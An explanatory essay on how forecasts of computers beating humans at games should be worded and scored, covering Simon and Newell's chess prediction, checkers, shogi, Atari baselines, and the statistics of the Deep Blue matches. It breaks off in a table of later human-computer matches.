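# When does a machine count as having beaten humans at a game? Defining and scoring forecast milestones

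## What a game forecast has to specify

Since the 1950s, researchers and game players have tried to predict when a computer would beat humans at chess, Go, poker and other games. Each prediction concerns a milestone, a stated achievement whose date people forecast. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, made one of the earliest and most quoted predictions on 14 November 1957, in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and the journal *Operations Research* published it early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The talk included four predictions, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints in full. The first was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" within ten years, "unless the rules bar it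 from competition".

Ten years later no computer held the title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but his title was not at stake, so Deep Blue did not become champion. The usual verdict is still that Simon and Newell were right about the event and about thirty years too early on the date. Crocker (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought their forecast would take a few more years to come true. He thought IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man, and that it would probably have lost in the preliminary rounds a challenger for the championship has to get through.

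The verdict of "right, but late" depends on a changed wording. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to Simon in 1998 to ask for the source, he remembered a prediction that a computer would "beat the world chess champion". Simon did not correct him, but pointed him to the article and called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* instead gives the prediction as a computer beating "a grand master", and reports Simon's admission that he was off by a factor of four. That factor, forty years instead of ten, is correct only if the 1997 match counts as the predicted event.

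The date depends on the wording. Computers had beaten grandmasters by 1989, when two grandmasters lost to Carnegie Mellon University's Hitech and Deep Thought, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. By February 1996, a computer had won a game against the reigning champion. Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* opens with the result of that month's match, in which Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4 to 2. No computer won a match against the champion until 1997. Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would hold the world title, which has never happened.

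### Champion, winner, stronger player

These events are even more clearly separate in checkers than in chess. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, came second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, at the 1990 US Open. That result earned it the right to play him for the title, according to Schaeffer, who led the project, and the American and English federations argued at length over the place of machines. The University of St Andrews' *History of Chinook* reports that Tinsley resigned his championship so that he could play Chinook, and the two met for a new man-machine title.

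In London in 1992, Chinook beat Tinsley, the best player in the world, in two games but lost the match, with four losses and 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. The university's account says that they drew six games in a second match in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew because of ill health, and the organisers declared Chinook the man-machine champion even though it had not won a game in that match. Tinsley died the following year. Keene (1997) judged in *Draught of change* that Chinook was by then clearly the strongest player in the world. It took first prize in the 1996 US championship, but the governing bodies still refused to recognise it as world champion.

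Suppose someone had adapted Simon and Newell's sentence to checkers, keeping the proviso and setting a deadline at the end of 1996. Chinook was the strongest player but did not hold the real title, so the forecast's score depends on whether the rules "bar it from competition". The rules barred Chinook from the title but not from all competition, since it had just won a national championship. A strict reader would mark the forecast wrong and a generous one would excuse it, and both could quote the text in support.

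Strength is the hardest of these properties to pin down, because nobody observes it directly. Players infer it from results, and in chess the standard tool is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that Arpad Elo designed for the United States Chess Federation and that FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted well after Simon and Newell had spoken. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

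expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have *d* = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a lead of 200 points the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. That figure is not a probability of winning. A player can average 0.76 with 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

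The same example shows why a single win over the champion is weak evidence that the challenger is stronger. In a game without draws, a challenger rated 200 points below the champion wins about 24 games in a hundred. If the games are independent, the challenger has about an 81% chance of winning at least one out of six (1 − 0.76^6). A forecast that "a computer will beat the champion", if it means winning a single game in a short match, will quite likely come true while the computer is still plainly weaker.

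Ratings also have limits, as Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Favourites with a 200-point lead score a little under 75% in practice, and FIDE's ratings have diverged from those of national federations, so a rating means little unless one knows whose list it comes from. Regan still judges the system reasonably reliable for projections. It also mattered to the builders of chess machines, because they had few chances to play the best humans and needed a way to estimate beforehand how their machines would do.

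### The six slots

A complete milestone has the form "program P beats reference human H at game G, under conditions C, by margin M, before date D." The reference human is the person or group whose play the program must beat. The conditions include the time control (the limit on each side's thinking time), the hardware, and how each side sees the game and enters its moves.

| Slot | What Simon and Newell put there | What goes wrong if it is empty |
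|---|---|---|
| P, program | Any digital computer | People add up wins by different programs, or by one that its builders rewrote between games, as if a single player had earned them. |
| H, reference human | Everyone in contention for the title | A win over some strong player passes for a win over the best. |
| G, game | Chess | A win at a version with pieces or phases removed passes for a win at the full game. |
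| C, conditions | Those of the championship, by implication | Nobody can tell whether a win at high speed, or with a room full of processors, counts. |
| M, margin | Whatever it takes to become champion | One good game counts for as much as a hundred. |
| D, date | Ten years on | The forecast can come true but can never fail. |

Simon and Newell specified half of these items with the single word "champion". They could rely on the chess world's existing procedures for deciding who could challenge, how long the match lasted and how fast the players had to move. This kept the forecast short but made it depend on an institution that could change its procedures or close, which is why they included the proviso. The deadline is also slightly ambiguous. It falls in November 1967 if the ten years are counted from the banquet, and in 1968 if they are counted from publication, but nothing happened between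 those dates to make the difference matter.

A forecaster who did not want to rely on the institution would have to write something longer, such as "Before 1 January 2000, one chess program will score more than half the points in a six-game match, at the time control of a world championship match, against the player then at the top of FIDE's rating list." This wording is clumsy and still does not specify whether the programmers may adjust the program overnight between games.

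### Settling the question

In forecasting, resolution is the decision that an event has or has not happened, and resolution criteria are the written conditions for making that decision. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, call these criteria the backbone of a question. Question writers must define their terms, think through borderline cases, name a source that will settle the matter and provide a fallback in case that source disappears. The title must also not mislead readers about how the question will resolve. Much of the confusion over Simon and Newell comes from a misleading title of this kind, because "computer beats champion" is used to label a sentence about something else.

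Metaculus also tests a question by asking whether a clairvoyant who can see every future fact could say definitely whether the event happened. It credits this test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but the idea is older. A "clairvoyance test" appears in the glossary of *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), which grew out of a 1973 version and taught analysts at the research institute SRI International how to interview experts about uncertain quantities. A quantity passes if the clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without asking for clarification. The manual's failing example is "price of wheat in 1980", because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on what day, at which exchange, and whether the buyer's or the seller's price. The closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago exchange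 passes. Decision analysts also call this the clarity test, and Ronald Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that its purpose is to make "sure we know what we are talking about".

Of Simon and Newell's four predictions, the chess one would give the clairvoyant the least trouble. Who was world champion in November 1967 is a matter of record, and only the proviso might need clarifying. The other three predictions were that a computer would discover and prove an "important" new mathematical theorem, that it would write music to which critics would grant "considerable aesthetic value", and that "most theories" in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements. To judge the first two of these, the clairvoyant would need to know who decides whether a theorem is important, and which critics, and how many, must value the music. The popular retelling of the chess forecast,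 that a computer will beat the world champion, is less precise than the original because it doesn't specify whether one game is enough or at what speed it must be played.

When a question fails the test, someone has to clarify it later, when the outcome is already known. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants that would "regularly" sell a dish made from cultured animal products. In late 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to define them.

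A question with clear terms can pass the test and still track the wrong thing. The same article describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved negatively because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. "Holds the world title" carries the same risk for games. It works very well for a forecaster who cares about titles, but most readers of a forecast about chess computers want to know how well the computers play, and for checkers in 1996 judging by title and judging by playing strength gave opposite answers.

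### Scoring the forecaster

Simon and Newell's predictions drew immediate criticism from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote to the journal. Their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summarized his complaint that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Calling a forecast "incorrect" is a crude way to assess it, especially nine years before it falls due. A more precise assessment requires a probability, which Simon and Newell did not give.

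The usual measure for forecasts that do come with probabilities is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of questions, take the average. Lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. At 50% the two results coincide, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25. That makes 0.25 a natural benchmark, the score of a person who answers every question with a shrug. Picking probabilities at random between 0 and 100% does worse, at about 0.33, as Levermore (2023) notes in scoring a 2016 survey of AI researchers.

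The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. Squaring the gap achieves this. If a forecaster's real belief is *q* and the stated probability is *p*, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the forecaster can control only the last term, which vanishes when *p* equals *q*. Brier's own version added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure on a yes-or-no question. Older scores need halving before anyone compares them with new ones.

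All of this assumes the outcome is clear. If the criteria are loose enough that a resolver could defensibly decide either way, the decision changes the score by p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1. That is 0 for a 50% forecast and 0.8, most of the scale, for a 90% forecast, so vague wording affects confident forecasters much more than hesitant ones. Suppose someone in 1990 gave a 90% chance that a computer would "beat the world chess champion" by the end of 1996. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. The forecast scores 0.01, close to perfect, if that game counts, and 0.81 if only a match counts.

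## Which humans must be beaten

A forecast that computers will "beat humans" at a game doesn't specify which humans, and the choice can move the date by decades. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play, then took about 49 years to become superhuman. The beginner here has an Elo rating of about 800, and the best human rating on record is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman, from some time before 1987 to 2017. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years, though people still dispute whether the last program in that period was superhuman.

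The upper end of the range of human skill also changes over time. AI Impacts thinks the record chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

### The candidates

The easiest human standard to beat is the median member of the public. Most people have never studied chess or Go, so a program passes them early, often before anyone thinks of arranging a game, which makes the date hard to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers test some programs only against experts, leaving no record of when those programs overtook an average person. The forecaster also has to say whether the median covers everybody or only people who know the rules.

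A high percentile of registered players measures rank within a pool of people who chose to join it. It is easy to compute but can be misread. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated StarCraft II players, which the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone misreported as a 99.8% win rate against humans. In a pool of 100,000 players, someone at the 99.8th percentile still ranks below 200 people and may lose to most of those 200.

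The gap between top amateurs and professionals is large in some games and barely exists in others. Chess players earn titles through their results, whatever they do for a living. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players must qualify to become professionals. Kimura, a shogi professional of twenty years, says in his lecture on artificial intelligence, *講演「人工知能について思うこと」*, that qualifying usually takes about ten years and took him twelve. Beating the best shogi amateur is therefore a clearly lower bar than beating a professional.

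"A computer will beat any professional" can mean that it will beat at least one professional or that it will beat whichever professional it plays. One win over the weakest professional, even on a bad day, would satisfy the first reading, but the second may require beating the champion.

Researchers sometimes pay a tester to play a game for a set time and use the resulting score as the human level. This measures competent play after limited practice, and it has mattered most for Atari video games. The reigning champion sets a much higher standard, but is only the winner of the last title match and not necessarily the best that humans can do. Some forecasters avoid defining a human level by naming a specific person to beat, as the parties to David Levy's chess bet and the Shodan Go Bet did.

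### Shogi from 1996 to 2017

These candidates are easiest to tell apart in shogi, because programs met them one at a time over about a decade. In the Japan Shogi Association's yearbook for 1996, professionals gave well-known forecasts of when a computer would beat a professional. Yoshiharu Habu, who held all seven major titles that year, said 2015. Toshiyuki Moriuchi, who later held the Meijin title, the oldest in the game, said 2010. Kunio Yonenaga, who had been Meijin in 1993, said it would never happen.

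Shogi programs beat strong amateurs first. Hitoshi Matsubara, a computer scientist and amateur 5-dan who has written shogi programs since 1977, recalls in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional players versus computer shogi") that he could rarely beat the programs after about 2005. The amateur champion Tōru Shimizugami lost to the program Gekisashi on 8 November 2008. Schreiber (2008), in *Computer beats amateur champion in 1 hour game*, called it the first such result in a one-hour game, though programs had already beaten top amateurs in 15-minute games that May. At the workshop where Shimizugami lost, another leading amateur, Yukio Kato, beat a different program, so even this milestone depends on which amateur one picks.

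The events involving professionals came later. The table compares the two dated answers with four readings of "a professional". An answer counts as too late if the event happened before the year given.

| Who counts as "a professional" | Event | Date | Habu's 2015 | Moriuchi's 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A women's champion | Akara 2010 beat Ichiyo Shimizu | 11 October 2010 | 5 years too late | Right |
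| A retired Meijin | Bonkras beat Kunio Yonenaga | 14 January 2012 | 3 years too late | 2 years too early |
| An active professional | Ponanza beat Shin'ichi Satō | 30 March 2013 | 2 years too late | 3 years too early |
| The reigning Meijin | Ponanza beat Amahiko Satō | 1 April and 20 May 2017 | 2 years too early | 7 years too early |

Women's professionals in shogi have their own ranks and titles and enter by a separate route, and in 2010 no woman had yet qualified for the main professional ranks. So whether Shimizu's defeat settles a question about "a professional" depends on a distinction in Japanese terminology that an English translation hides. Matsubara, who was responsible for the computer side that day, described it as the first win over a professional. His later lecture slides, *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How will artificial intelligence change the world?", 2015), mark three separate firsts: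 the wins over Shimizu, then a male former professional, then an active male professional.

Yonenaga's defeat took place on 14 January 2012, a year later than the date in those slides. He had already lost a fast online game to the same program on 21 December 2011, so someone who counts that game can still put the milestone in 2011. He was 68 and had retired from competition, so his loss did not strictly refute his "never" if the yearbook's question was about active professionals.

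In 2013 five active shogi professionals each played one program. Kōru Abe won the first game on 23 March, and a week later Shin'ichi Satō became the first to lose. Hiroyuki Miura, who played last, was the strongest of the five and belonged to the ten-player class that competes for the right to challenge the Meijin. He lost to GPS Shogi on 20 April, and the programs took the series with three wins, one loss and a draw. A forecaster whose milestone required beating a leading professional, but not the champion, would use the date of Miura's loss, only three weeks after Satō's.

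The last row has two dates because the Meijin played two games, both of which he lost. Kimura says the organisers chose five hours of thinking time each because three was a little short and six would tire the human. He thought the conditions let a human play at full strength.

The range in the table is seven years for a single question put to leading experts on the game. Suppose one of them had given an 80% chance that a computer would beat a professional by the end of 2012. The Brier score would be 0.04 if Shimizu's game counts, but 0.64 if the computer had to beat an active member of the main professional ranks.

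Habu's answer is harder to score the way people retell it. A history of computer shogi from the early 2000s reports that someone asked him in 1996 when a computer would beat *him*, and that he said 2015, which makes it a forecast about one named top player. The Seattle Times' *Computers Are Still No Match For Japan's Shogi Masters* (1999) also framed the question around Habu, and found predictions ranging from ten years to never. Habu never played an official match against a program, so there is no event to test his answer as a forecast about himself, although people often cite it as remarkably accurate.

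### Who agreed to play

The order of the rows reflects both rising machine strength and what the Shogi Association allowed. In October 2005 the association forbade its professionals to play computers in public without permission. Matsubara notes that such games were becoming close at about that time. The association let Akira Watanabe, holder of the Ryūō title, play the program Bonanza in March 2007, and Watanabe won.

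The Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main society of computer researchers, wanted to mark its fiftieth anniversary in 2010 by beating a top professional. According to Matsubara, the society originally planned to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn, and a top player, preferably Habu, in 2010. A prospective sponsor withdrew, the financial crisis of 2008 deterred others, and only the match against a women's professional took place under the society's name. In its formal challenge, reprinted by TechWave (2010), the society claimed to have a program strong enough to rank with the Meijin. The association accepted and named Shimizu as the first opponent.

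So the date on which a program first beats a given class of player is the later of two dates, the one on which it becomes strong enough and the one on which somebody in that class agrees to play. The 1996 question, like most forecasts of this kind, was presumably about the first. Go had little of this delay. Sixth Tone gives 2015 for the first win over a professional and 2017 for the win over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. In shogi the corresponding gap was four years if one starts from 2013, and programs were certainly improving during those years. On Floodgate, a server where shogi programs play one another for ratings, the top rating rose from 3113 in May 2013 to 3626 in May 2015. By the Elo formula, a lead of 513 points means an expected score of about 0.95. The best program of 2015 would thus have crushed the best of 2013, when programs were already beating good professionals,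 and it was still two years before any of them met a Meijin. (Ratings that programs earn against one another may overstate the difference a human opponent would notice.)

### Overtaken without a match

The society settled its own question in the autumn of 2015, without a match against a top player. In *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (Matsubara, 2015), a declaration dated 11 September and printed in the November issue of the society's journal, the committee's chairman announced that the project was over because it had in effect met its goal. He regretted that no top professional had played a program since the project began, and relied instead on an analysis which found that programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015. By "caught up" he meant that the computer would probably win more than it lost over many games, not that it would win every time.

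That is a usable definition. In Elo terms, it requires a rating difference above zero, which can exist whether or not anyone plays. But the evidence behind the declaration is harder to follow. For the analysis, it cites an article by Yoshiyuki Kotani in the August 2014 issue, which cannot have reported the position in February 2015. Either the article describes an earlier stage of the work or one of the dates is wrong.

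Matsubara also filled three roles that no forecasting site would let one person combine. In his account of the 2010 match, he predicted that computers would reach the level of the top professionals by 2015 at the latest. He then led the committee that wanted this to happen and, in 2015, wrote the statement that it had.

The public results did not support him much either. In the spring of 2015, five professionals beat five programs by three games to two. In slides from that May, Matsubara called it in effect a handicap match, because the organisers froze the programs months in advance, lent them to the professionals for practice and limited each to one computer. He also said that a full-strength program would already win more games than it lost against Habu.

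He was probably right. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)*, a conference paper from October 2015, independently rated the best programs level with the best humans. A later instalment, *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (Takizawa, 2019), changed "the same as" to "stronger than". The Meijin's two losses in 2017 fit that sequence, but they don't show whether programs overtook the best humans in 2014, 2015 or 2016. A forecaster whose deadline fell in those years would have had to accept expert judgement or leave the question open.

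Matsubara had foreseen something like this. His slides warned that the top players might never play and that people would find that the machines had already passed them. He contrasted this with Othello, where the best human did play a program, in 1997, but so late that the computer won overwhelmingly. In chess, he wrote, Kasparov was probably still the stronger player on a sober view, even though Deep Blue won their 1997 match.

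### Titles that split or change hands

The declaration has a footnote on what "top professional" means. Matsubara admits that the term has no clear definition and takes it to mean a strong player who has held several titles, such as Meijin or Ryūō, for several years or more. Amahiko Satō did not meet that description in 2017. He had won his first major title, the Meijin, from Habu only the year before. Habu still held three others, and Watanabe was Ryūō. By the society's own footnote, then, the famous match of 2017 was not against a top professional, even though it was against the reigning Meijin. (Habu had entered the tournament that chose Ponanza's opponent, and lost to Satō on the way.)

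A forecast can name a title or a person, and the two no longer refer to the same opponent once the title changes hands. A forecast that a computer will beat the Meijin applies to whoever holds that title, so it comes true sooner if the champion is weak. If the forecast names Habu instead, it depends on one man, who gets older and may decline to play.

Chess had a worse problem in 1997 because it had two champions. In 1993 Kasparov and his challenger, Nigel Short, broke with FIDE and played for the title under their own organisation. FIDE stripped Kasparov of its championship, and Anatoly Karpov won the match for the vacant title. Karpov was still FIDE's champion when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, and nobody had arranged a match between Deep Blue and Karpov.

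Anyone who had written "the world chess champion, as recognised by FIDE" into a question would therefore have had to resolve it as "no" that month, even though newspapers reported that the world champion had lost. The two titles merged again in October 2006, and that December the sole champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a six-game match to the program Deep Fritz by 4 to 2. A question writer who specified an undisputed champion would date the milestone to 2006, more than nine years after the date usually given.

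Most people accept 1997 anyway, with good reason, because Kasparov had never lost his title over the board and was the highest-rated player in the world. If a forecast question had required a machine to beat the top player on FIDE's rating list, that player would have been Kasparov in 1997. In January 1994, however, it would have been Karpov, because FIDE had left Kasparov and Short off the list after they broke away.

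The split also changed what FIDE's title measured. From late 1997 the federation decided its championship by a large knockout of short matches, and in 1999 Alexander Khalifman won it while ranked outside the world's top forty. Habu, also a strong chess player, said in a July 2000 interview quoted by ChessBase that the system was "not appropriate for selecting the true champion". At that time, a program that beat FIDE's world champion could have been beating a player ranked below dozens of others.

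### Predicting a class of strength

One response to these difficulties is to forecast a level of play rather than a win over a particular opponent. Allis's doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), sorted games by how well he expected programs to play them in 2000. The classes were amateur, grandmaster, world champion and above champion, plus one for solved games, meaning those for which the result of perfect play was known. The survey *Games Solved: Now and in the Future* (2002), by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck, used the same scheme for 2010. Müller's *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023) updated that survey.

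Their forecasts for 2010 were mostly right. They expected Go programs to still play at amateur level on the full board, and in 2011 Zen, one of the strongest, reached 5-dan on an online server, a strong amateur grade. They expected shogi programs to reach grandmaster level, and in 2011 the developer of Bonkras rated the leading programs as equal to low- and middle-ranked professionals. They expected chess programs to be stronger than the human world champion, which nobody disputed by 2010. They also expected checkers and Othello to be solved. A team led by Schaeffer, of the Chinook project, solved checkers in 2007, but no solution of Othello appeared until 2023.

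"Solved" is the easiest of these classes to judge because it involves no human. Someone publishes a proof or a computation, and others can check it. The other classes are convenient for forecasters but hard to judge. Shogi has no grandmasters, so somebody has to decide which professional rank is equivalent. Even in chess, grandmasters range from the champion to players rated several hundred points lower, who would expect to lose nearly every game to him. One advantage of using a class instead of a particular opponent is that a rating list or a panel of experts can place a program in it without a public match. Takizawa did this in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004*, placing the best shogi programs at about amateur 5-dan. He also predicted that a program would beat a professional "in the near future", but he gave no date that a judge could check.

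### Atari: the tester and the record holder

Video games have no Meijin, so researchers had to create a reference human. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a program called DQN that learned dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen image and the score. For comparison they employed a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice on each game. They then expressed the program's result as

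normalised score = (program − random) / (tester − random)

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. A value of 100% means that the program did as well as the tester.

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score is 399.5/30.1, or 1,327%. But the best human score in Breakout is 864, the most the game allows. Using that instead of the tester's score, DQN's normalised score is 399.5/862.3, or about 46%.

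Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) generalized this objection in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They proposed a standard test called SABER, which uses human world records as the baseline instead of the tester's scores. They argued that records better represent the human level. They tested Rainbow, then one of the leading programs, and their own improved version of it, and found that learning programs were "far from solving most of the Atari games". The same results that had supported talk of superhuman play fell well short of it when compared with the records instead of the tester's scores.

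Later programs widened the gap between the two verdicts. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the tester's score on all 57 games of the usual set. *GDI* (2021) introduced a program that beat the world record in 22 of those games, and counted that as an advance on all earlier programs, including Agent57. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives game-by-game scores measured against world records for Agent57, DeepMind's MuZero and Go-Explore, a program built for games that demand long exploration. By 2023 the most world records beaten by any program was 24. A forecast that AI would "outperform humans on all Atari games" had therefore come true in 2020 if the baseline was the tester's score, but was still less than half fulfilled in 2023 if it was the world record.

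Neither baseline is obviously fair. The tester practised for two hours, while a program like Agent57 trained on more than ten billion frames, or over five years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. A tester with a month to practise would have set a higher bar, but nobody knows how much higher. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a recent set of small puzzle games for testing AI, has again raised the question of how skilled and practised the comparison group should be.

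World records, by contrast, are too high a standard. Some were set by enthusiasts who played one game for decades, in sessions lasting many hours, whereas researchers commonly stopped their programs after five or thirty minutes. SABER addresses part of this problem by letting the program keep playing, but the scores still aren't directly comparable. A record is the best single run anyone has submitted, while researchers usually report a program's average over many runs. A program could usually outplay the record holder and still have an average score below the record.

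## How many games make a win

When a machine plays a human, "beat" can mean one good result or a lasting advantage. "A computer will beat the world champion" has at least four readings. It could mean that the computer wins one game, or that it wins one match (an agreed set of games decided by the total score). It could also mean that the computer takes more than half the points over a long run of games, or that it shows sustained superiority, an advantage that holds over many games, opponents and occasions, including rematches for which the human has had time to prepare. In chess, these readings give 1996, 1997, 2004 (on one way of counting) and 2006, respectively.

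### The arithmetic of a short match

Take a game without draws first. A player rated 100 Elo points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)), or 0.36, and so wins 36 games in a hundred. The chance that this player wins a best-of-five match is the chance of winning three, four or five games if the two sides play out all five:

10(0.36)³(0.64)² + 5(0.36)⁴(0.64) + (0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.19 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.25

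So the weaker side wins one match in four. If it can try again after each defeat, its chance of winning at least one of three matches is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Forecasts usually concern a machine's first win, which is likely to come early, possibly while the machine is still the weaker player.

Draws make upsets rarer. A simple model that includes them treats each chess game as two coin tosses, each worth half a point. Two heads are a win, two tails a loss, and one of each a draw. Half the games between equal players then end in draws, as half did in Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov. The table gives a machine's chance of passing each of four possible tests, depending on its true strength.

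| Test | Machine 100 points weaker | Equal | Machine 100 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins at least one game of six | 57% | 82% | 96% |
| Wins a six-game match (3½ points or more) | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| Scores at least 5 points out of 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| Scores at least 13 points out of 20 | under 0.1% | 4% | 51% |

The first test hardly separates the three machines. The second is better, but an equal machine still passes it 39% of the time. Weaker and equal machines rarely pass the last two, but a machine that is 100 points stronger often fails them too. A forecaster who adopts either of these should therefore expect a later date.

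### Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue met the first test on 10 February 1996, when it won the opening game of its match against Kasparov in Philadelphia. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Kasparov took the loss as a warning, looked for weaknesses in the program's play and won three of the remaining five games. Observers expected his dominance to grow if the match went on. Before the rematch in New York in May 1997, most experts thought he would score at least four points out of six.

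He scored 2½. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, which made it the winner by 3½ to 2½. Its average score was 3.5/6, or 0.583. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating lead that would produce an average score of *s*:

*d* = 400 log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*))

A score of 0.583 corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points, but the uncertainty is much larger than the lead. The six results (two 1s, three ½s and a 0) have a standard deviation of 0.344, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.140. A rough 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.86 for the average score, and about −140 to +310 for the rating lead. Kasparov was rated 2820 at the time, so the match result alone was compatible with a Deep Blue rating anywhere from 2680, a strong grandmaster some way behind the leaders, to above 3100, stronger than any human before or since. With the same average score and share of draws, Deep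 Blue would have needed about 66 games before the interval for its rating lead excluded zero.

IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*, calls the result a "resounding victory". Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated the Deep Blue team on reaching the holy grail of computer chess, but when they asked whether the machine was now better than the best human, they answered "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also objected that IBM had bought the right to play him instead of earning it against other grandmasters, some of whom, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given the machine more trouble.

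The second game shows how little separated the two outcomes. Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov, and he resigned. Within a day, analysts on the internet had found that he could have forced a draw by checking the king for ever. Had he seen it, and had the other games gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3. Deep Blue would not have beaten him, and since the next matches between programs and world champions were drawn as well, the date for "a computer wins a match against the world champion" would have moved from 1997 to 2006. (Such counterfactuals run both ways. Deep Blue also missed a draw, in the first game.)

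Grading the moves instead of the results can yield more evidence from six games. Regan did this using Rybka 3, a strong later chess program, as the judge, and converted the accuracy of each side's moves into a rating. For the 1997 match he got 2850 for Deep Blue and 2585 for Kasparov, with error bars of 190 and 260 points. For 1996, when Deep Blue lost by two points, he got 2915 and 2610. On this measure the machine played more accurately in both matches, but Schaeffer and Plaat concluded the opposite from watching the games in 1997. Regan notes that the method really measures similarity to Rybka, and another computer may resemble Rybka in ways that have little to do with winning. This bias may explain part of Deep Blue's advantage in the ratings. The method also gives no credit for setting the opponent hard problems.

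### The rematch nobody played

Kasparov immediately challenged IBM to ten more games over twenty days. IBM refused that September and retired the machine. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Keene called six games a "decidedly small sample" and expected chess players to remain unconvinced. Kasparov complained that the two sides stood "at one match all". He led by 6½ points to 5½ over the two matches combined, but IBM had rebuilt the machine between them, so the total isn't a score against a single opponent.

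Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main programmers, made a second attempt. Quah (2000) reports in *Awaiting foreign flavours* that after leaving IBM, Hsu paid for the rights to the chess chip so that he could offer Kasparov a match. In January 2000 Hsu announced that he was giving up because Kasparov was no longer interested. Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, disputed this in a reply printed by Crowther (2000) in *The Week in Chess 271*. Williams said that Kasparov was willing to play under the right conditions, but that Hsu first had to get a machine running and prove it against other opponents. Hsu answered that he had found the initial conditions reasonable, but that the sponsors he knew wanted a title match. IBM clearly refused in 1997, but the two men's accounts conflict over who refused in 1999.

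A third match probably wouldn't have settled whether the 1997 result was a fluke, though Quah wrote that computer scientists and chess players had expected it to do so "once and for all". Ten games with the same scoring rate and the same share of draws give an interval of roughly −90 to +240 points, which still includes zero. Without a rematch, however, the record ends on a win. Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, lost two fast games to Kasparov in 1989, Deep Blue lost in 1996 and won in 1997, and then IBM stopped. A challenger who keeps returning until the first win and then retires will always finish as the winner, whatever its strength. IBM may have had good commercial reasons for stopping, but the effect on the evidence is the same.

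### From drawn matches to lost ones

The table compares Deep Blue's matches with the best-known matches of the programs that came after it. The last column gives the chance that a machine would do at least that well against an equal opponent if each game were two coin tosses.

| Match | Machine's score | Implied Elo lead | Chance of at least this score between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, February 1996 | 2–4 | −120 | 93% |
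| Deep Blue–Kasparov, May 1997 | 3½–2½ | +58 | 39% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, October 2002 | 4–4 | 0 | 60% |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, January–February 2003 | 3–3 | 0 | 61% |
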